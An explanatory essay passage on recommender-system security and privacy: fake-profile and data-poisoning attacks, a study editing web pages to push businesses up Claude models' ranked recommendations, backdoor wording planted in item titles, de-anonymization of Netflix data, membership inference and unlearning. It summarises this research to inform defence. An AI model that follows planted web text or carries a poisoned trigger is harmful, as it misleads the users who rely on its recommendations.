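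In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. It pointed to endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and a highly personalized recommender, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed their effects on users' wellbeing. It also found that people could too easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a final ruling.

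The Commission suggested remedies such as changing the recommender and introducing effective screen breaks, including at night. A break that stops the feed differs from the Chinese platform's reminders, which were videos in a feed designed to keep people watching. Regulators would still need usage data from the following weeks to find out whether people slept or returned to the feed when the break ended.

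## Are larger recommenders easier to attack, and do they leak more?

Attackers can often influence a recommender without inside knowledge, because anyone with an account can add to its training data. It is hard to tell from most studies whether larger models make this easier, because each study usually tests one kind of model, on its own data and with its own share of fake users.

### Fake profiles

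*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl of GroupLens Research, warned that unscrupulous producers might lie to a recommender to get their products recommended more often than competitors'. GroupLens's formula shows how this could work. Suppose a reader's average rating is 3, and the only neighbour who has rated an article has a correlation of 0.5 with the reader and rated it 1 point below the neighbour's own average. The predicted rating is 2. An attacker then adds three profiles that copy the reader's tastes closely enough to have a correlation of 0.9, and each rates the article 2 points above its own average. The adjustment to the reader's average becomes (0.5 × (−1) + 3 × 0.9 × 2) / (0.5 + 2.7), or about 1.5, so the prediction rises to about 4.5.

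Amazon's item-to-item method is harder to manipulate. If 100 fake customers buy an unknown product together with a bestseller that 10,000 real customers own, the cosine similarity of the two products is only about 0.1. If they buy it with a niche item that has 100 real buyers, the similarity is about 0.7. In early experiments, item-based methods withstood many attacks that worked on user-based ones, but attacks aimed at a group with distinctive tastes still succeeded.

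Mobasher, Burke and colleagues traced these weaknesses mostly to recommenders' openness and their reliance on users' own judgements, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. Modern recommenders have both properties, whatever their size.

### Poisoning factorization and deep models

The early attacks followed simple recipes, such as rating random films and giving the target film the top score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, turned the choice of fake ratings into an optimization problem:

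$$\max_{\text{fake ratings}} \; R\big(\text{predictions of a model trained on real and fake ratings}\big)$$

Here *R* measures the attacker's success, such as the predicted rating of one film or the damage to all predictions. Li and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and the data. Their most damaging profiles rated films chosen at random, which a simple statistical test could detect. A second version imitated normal users' choices and passed the test, but was slightly less effective.

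An attacker may not need to know which model a company uses. Chen, Xu and colleagues designed fake users to fool neighbourhood methods and found that the same users also fooled matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering (*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, 2019).

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed for a deep model, NeuMF. On a MovieLens dataset with 943 users, a randomly chosen film appeared in the top 10 recommendations for 0.25% of users before the attack. Adding fake users equal to 5% of the real ones raised this to 1.51%, or from about 2 people to about 14. Adding 0.5% raised it only to 0.34%. On a music dataset, the attack increased the share of listeners who were recommended unpopular artists more than 50-fold, but only from 0.03% to 1.61%. A detector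 trained to recognize suspicious rating patterns missed about 30% of the fake users.

Critics had doubted that such attacks were practical, since 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lowered the requirement to between 0.05% and 0.1%. Its fake users link the target to a second item that is easier to recommend to the intended audience, so the target benefits from that item's popularity. Against a matrix factorization model trained on Amazon book data, fake users equal to 0.1% of real ones put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of users, while the closest earlier method achieved nothing. With 0.05%, the share of users was 0.38%.

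Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker would still have to get past registration limits and bot detection. The share of fake users can also be misleading on a small dataset. MovieLens 1M has about 6,000 users, so 0.05% of them is three accounts. On a service with 3 billion users, it would be 1.5 million. If the required share stayed the same, user growth would make a broad attack much harder. But an attacker targeting only people interested in beekeeping might need far fewer accounts.

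### Old and new models under the same attack

To find out whether complexity itself adds risk, researchers have to attack simple and complex models under the same conditions. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) reports such a test of four models. Two are matrix factorization and NeuMF. The others, LightGCN and SGL, are graph neural networks, which spread information along the links between users and the items they have chosen. SGL is also trained to give consistent results when some of the data changes. These are the shares of users who had a target item in their top 50 after an attack called AUSH, which uses a neural network to generate realistic fake profiles:

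| Model | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | CiaoDVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 54.3% | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| NeuMF | 43.0% | 5.8% | 98.9% |
| LightGCN | 51.0% | 1.3% | 21.0% |
| SGL | 5.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Matrix factorization was by far the weakest on MovieLens 1M, while NeuMF was the weakest on CiaoDVD, a set of film ratings from a review site. SGL appeared to resist attack in these tests, which the study attributes to its extra training signal, but a different attack put target items in the top 50 for 41.3% of SGL's users on CiaoDVD. There was one fake account for every five real ones, far more than an attacker could expect to control on a large platform.

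*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) compares two factorization models with two neural networks. On MovieLens 1M, a simple attack put target films in the top 50 for 97.6% of users with one factorization model and 4.0% with the other. For the neural networks, the figures were 57.9% and 100%. The results varied more within each family than between the two families.

The study also tests a defence. Just before making recommendations for someone, the system briefly retrains the model on data from the users most similar to them. Most of these users are genuine, so the retraining weakens the influence of fake ones. The researchers found deep models "generally easier to defend". Against one strong attack on MovieLens 1M, the target films' share fell to 1.6% and 12.8% with the neural networks, but only to 56.4% and 25.2% with the factorization models.

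The results on Yelp, a dataset of business reviews, are less favourable to deep models. Even with the defence, another attack put target items in the top 500 for 81.0% of users with one neural network, compared with 17.0% for ordinary matrix factorization. The defence also raised that network's response time from 0.16 to 1.27 seconds per user.

In a third comparison, *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020), fake ratings disturbed the predictions of traditional collaborative filtering more than those of graph models. The most robust system included a fraud detector that reduced the weight of suspicious accounts during training.

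These comparisons don't support a general rule that complex models are easier to poison. The dataset, the attack and the defence all had large effects, and the ranking of the models changed with them. All the tests used research models and public datasets, so they don't show how a trillion-parameter model would respond.

### Generative recommenders

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, attacked generative recommenders that, like YouTube's PLUM, write semantic IDs. They say it is unclear whether this design inherits, reduces or amplifies the older risks. Their main test model was built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

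The attack promotes an item only to people who have just interacted with a particular popular product. In one example, it moved a metal clamp from outside the model's top 50 to first place for a shopper whose history ended with a digital caliper.

When fake histories made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of such shoppers with the target in their top 10 rose by 36.7 percentage points for industrial products and 21.5 points for office products. For short videos it rose by 23.2 points. Recommendations for everyone else stayed about as accurate, so a company that watched only its overall metrics might not notice the attack. A standard fraud detector set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones.

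These figures can't be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' 1.51%, although they look much worse. Zhang and colleagues count only people who have just chosen the popular product, while Huang and colleagues count everyone. A crude version of the new attack, with mostly random histories, also worked well on industrial products as long as each fake history contained the popular product just before the target. Without that product, it had almost no effect. Mao and colleagues exploited a similar link between two items in older models, so the weakness may come from learning which items go together, which every collaborative filter does. Running the same attack on a matrix factorization would help settle this, but *AlignPoison* compares attacks only on generative models.

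The attacker also needs to get the recommender's suggestions for many invented histories. Zhang and colleagues assume this access and leave a systematic study of defences to others.

### Attacks through text

A traditional collaborative filter ignores what a seller writes about a product, so a seller who wants to manipulate it needs fake customers. A recommender that reads text can be influenced by the description alone. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls systems that rely on text especially vulnerable to such manipulation. It adds that language models can help defenders, because their general knowledge lets them recognize kinds of fraud missing from a company's labelled examples.

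Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, measured how much editing one web page could change a web-reading chatbot's recommendations. They asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of real businesses, such as hotels, and saved the pages the models found. They then edited one page that already mentioned the business they wanted to promote, and gave the model the same pages again in the same order. A second language model proposed each edit and revised it after seeing the result, up to 20 times.

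The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Each trial allowed many attempts, so a single edit had a less than 50% chance of working. When the researchers repeated the successful edits in new sessions, the edits worked again 80.5% of the time on average. Plain statements about rankings generally worked better than commands addressed to the model. A filter that checked only for hidden commands would therefore miss many of the effective edits. A false claim on a hotel's own website also looks much like ordinary advertising.

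Caville and colleagues tested what happens after a model has received the page. On the live web, a search engine might never select the edited page, or a filter might remove the false claim. They also edited one page at a time, but rival businesses might all edit theirs, and earlier research suggests that one business's gains may not last if its rivals do the same.

Some defences check the text or the user's history before the recommender uses them. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) describes an attack that plants particular wording in item titles in the training data. It also describes a scanner that uses a language model to flag abnormal titles, which was effective on three datasets. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes a method that finds items in a person's history that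 seldom occur with the others, then deletes or replaces them. This could also remove items that reflect a genuine but unusual interest.

Semantic IDs may give sellers and creators a subtler way to influence recommendations. A creator who changes a video's title or images might move its code closer to those of popular videos. In a system with arbitrary row numbers, a creator could not do this without changing how viewers behave.

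### Identifying people in released data

The best-known privacy failure in the field came from a published dataset, not from an attack on a model. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied the ratings that Netflix had released for its contest. They calculated that someone who knew eight of a customer's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, could single out that customer in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. For 68% of customers, two ratings were enough if the dates were accurate to within three days.

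A few ratings are enough to identify a customer because most films have few viewers. Suppose three obscure films have each been rated by one customer in 200. If those ratings were independent, the chance that a customer had rated all three would be 1 in 8 million. Among 480,000 customers, we would expect 0.06 to match by chance, so anyone who does match is probably the right person.

Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches. A few public ratings could reveal all the other films a person had rated on Netflix, including ones that suggested their politics or sexuality. After a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010.

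A larger recommender makes this attack easier only if someone releases or steals its data. But a longer user history gives an attacker more to match and reveals more once the match succeeds.

### What recommendations reveal

Joseph Calandrino and colleagues showed in *"You Might Also Like"* (2011) that recommendations can leak private activity even when the company keeps its data secret. They studied Amazon, the music site Last.fm, the book site LibraryThing and the recommendation site Hunch.

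In one method, an attacker infers a person's purchases by watching public "similar items" lists change. Suppose the attacker knows from someone's reviews that they own five unusual books. If a sixth book suddenly appears or rises in the lists of all five, a customer who owns them has probably just bought it, and that customer may well be the reviewer.

Another method attacks a neighbourhood recommender with fake accounts. The attacker gives several accounts the same purchases the target is known to have made. The system then treats the target as the fake accounts' nearest neighbour, so any new item it recommends to them probably comes from the target's private history.

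Both attacks work best when one person's behaviour has a visible effect. A purchase changes the list for a book with 5 buyers much more than the list for a book with 50,000. A deep model combines evidence from many people and usually shows each user a personal feed instead of a public list, which probably makes the same inference harder. More frequent updates might make it easier, because each update would include fewer other purchases.

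### Membership inference and memorization

Researchers have several ways to test what a trained model reveals. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Data extraction tries to make the model output its training data. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) considers inversion, which tries to reconstruct a model's input from its output. This matters for recommenders built on language models because the input may include a user's history.

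A recommender can leak membership, meaning whether someone's data was used to train it, because it tends to suggest popular items to people it has no data on and items resembling past choices to people in its training data. An attacker who knows part of a person's history and sees their recommendations can look for this resemblance. In 2021 Minxing Zhang and colleagues built such an attack, using a recommender of their own to learn how the two cases differ. It worked on older types of recommender, so a model does not have to be large to leak membership.

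Clearer evidence about size comes from language models, which some generative recommenders start from. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares models from the Pythia family, which differ only in size. The larger ones revealed more real email addresses from their training data, and the leakage grew faster than the models did. Larger models in two other families were also better at inferring personal attributes. But membership inference was not systematically more successful on larger models.

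The study also shows that leakage is easy to overstate. In its main test, the model produced 1,632 strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 (1.7%) were real addresses from the training data. A generative recommender can similarly produce a plausible sequence of videos that no one in its training data watched. To show memorization, a researcher would have to find a distinctive sequence from one person's history that the model reproduces much more often than a similar model trained without that person's data.

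These results for text may not apply to recommenders. An email address can appear verbatim many times in training data, while a sequence of hundreds of videos is probably unique to one person and may appear only once. Platforms also normally show users only a short list of items, which gives attackers less information than unrestricted access to a language model would. A company's employees, or anyone who steals the model, would have much more access.

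### Removing one person's data

Deleting someone's history from a database does not delete its effect on a trained model. In matrix factorization, a company can erase the user's vector at once, but the user's ratings also helped set the vector of every film they rated. The remaining trace is tiny for a film that 50,000 others rated, but it may be considerable for a film that only 4 others rated.

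YouTube's 2016 retrieval network computes a user's vector from their current history, so deleting the history also removes the vector. But the history's effect on the shared parameters remains, and in a deep network that effect is spread across layers used for every user.

The surest way to remove the effect of a person's data is to train a new model from scratch without it. Doing this for each request takes a lot of computation, but a company could collect requests and apply them at its next regular retraining. If the new version starts from the old version's parameters, some of the effect may persist. Engineers can reduce the computation by dividing users into, say, 20 groups and training a separate model on each, so that one deletion requires retraining only one of the 20 models. Dividing users this way suits recommenders poorly because collaborative filtering depends on comparing as many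 users as possible.

Removing a fake user's influence is technically much the same problem. The real-time defence from 2023 includes a proof that brief retraining on a chosen subset of the data brings the model's loss within a known distance of the lowest possible loss on that subset. The proof requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Deep networks do not meet this condition, and neither does ordinary matrix factorization, whose loss is convex in the user vectors alone or the item vectors alone, but not in both together. Even if the loss is low, an attacker might still be able to detect traces of the removed data.

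### Fewer features and longer histories

In slides for a 2024 conference talk on HSTU, Zhai and colleagues suggest that dropping a large number of features "enables privacy-friendly next-generation systems". They offer no measurements, but the idea is plausible in some ways. A system with thousands of hand-engineered features may keep many summaries of the same behaviour in different databases, each with its own access rules and deletion schedule. A single sequence of actions is easier to audit and delete. If some of the dropped features used other data, such as a person's location or activity on other websites, the company could also stop collecting it.

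If a company deletes someone's click rate on travel videos but keeps the sequence of actions it was calculated from, the company knows as much as before. An intruder who steals the sequence learns far more than one who steals only the click rate, because the sequence also includes the time of each click and everything the person watched in between.

According to the same slides, deep models that came before generative recommenders already often had to handle histories of 10,000 to 100,000 events per user. Generative recommenders make the history more central because it replaces other inputs.

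Whether the change helps privacy therefore depends largely on how long the company keeps the sequence. A platform could test this by limiting every history to the most recent three months and measuring the loss in accuracy. At Yandex, longer histories improved rankings at least as much as a far larger network did, so the loss could be noticeable.
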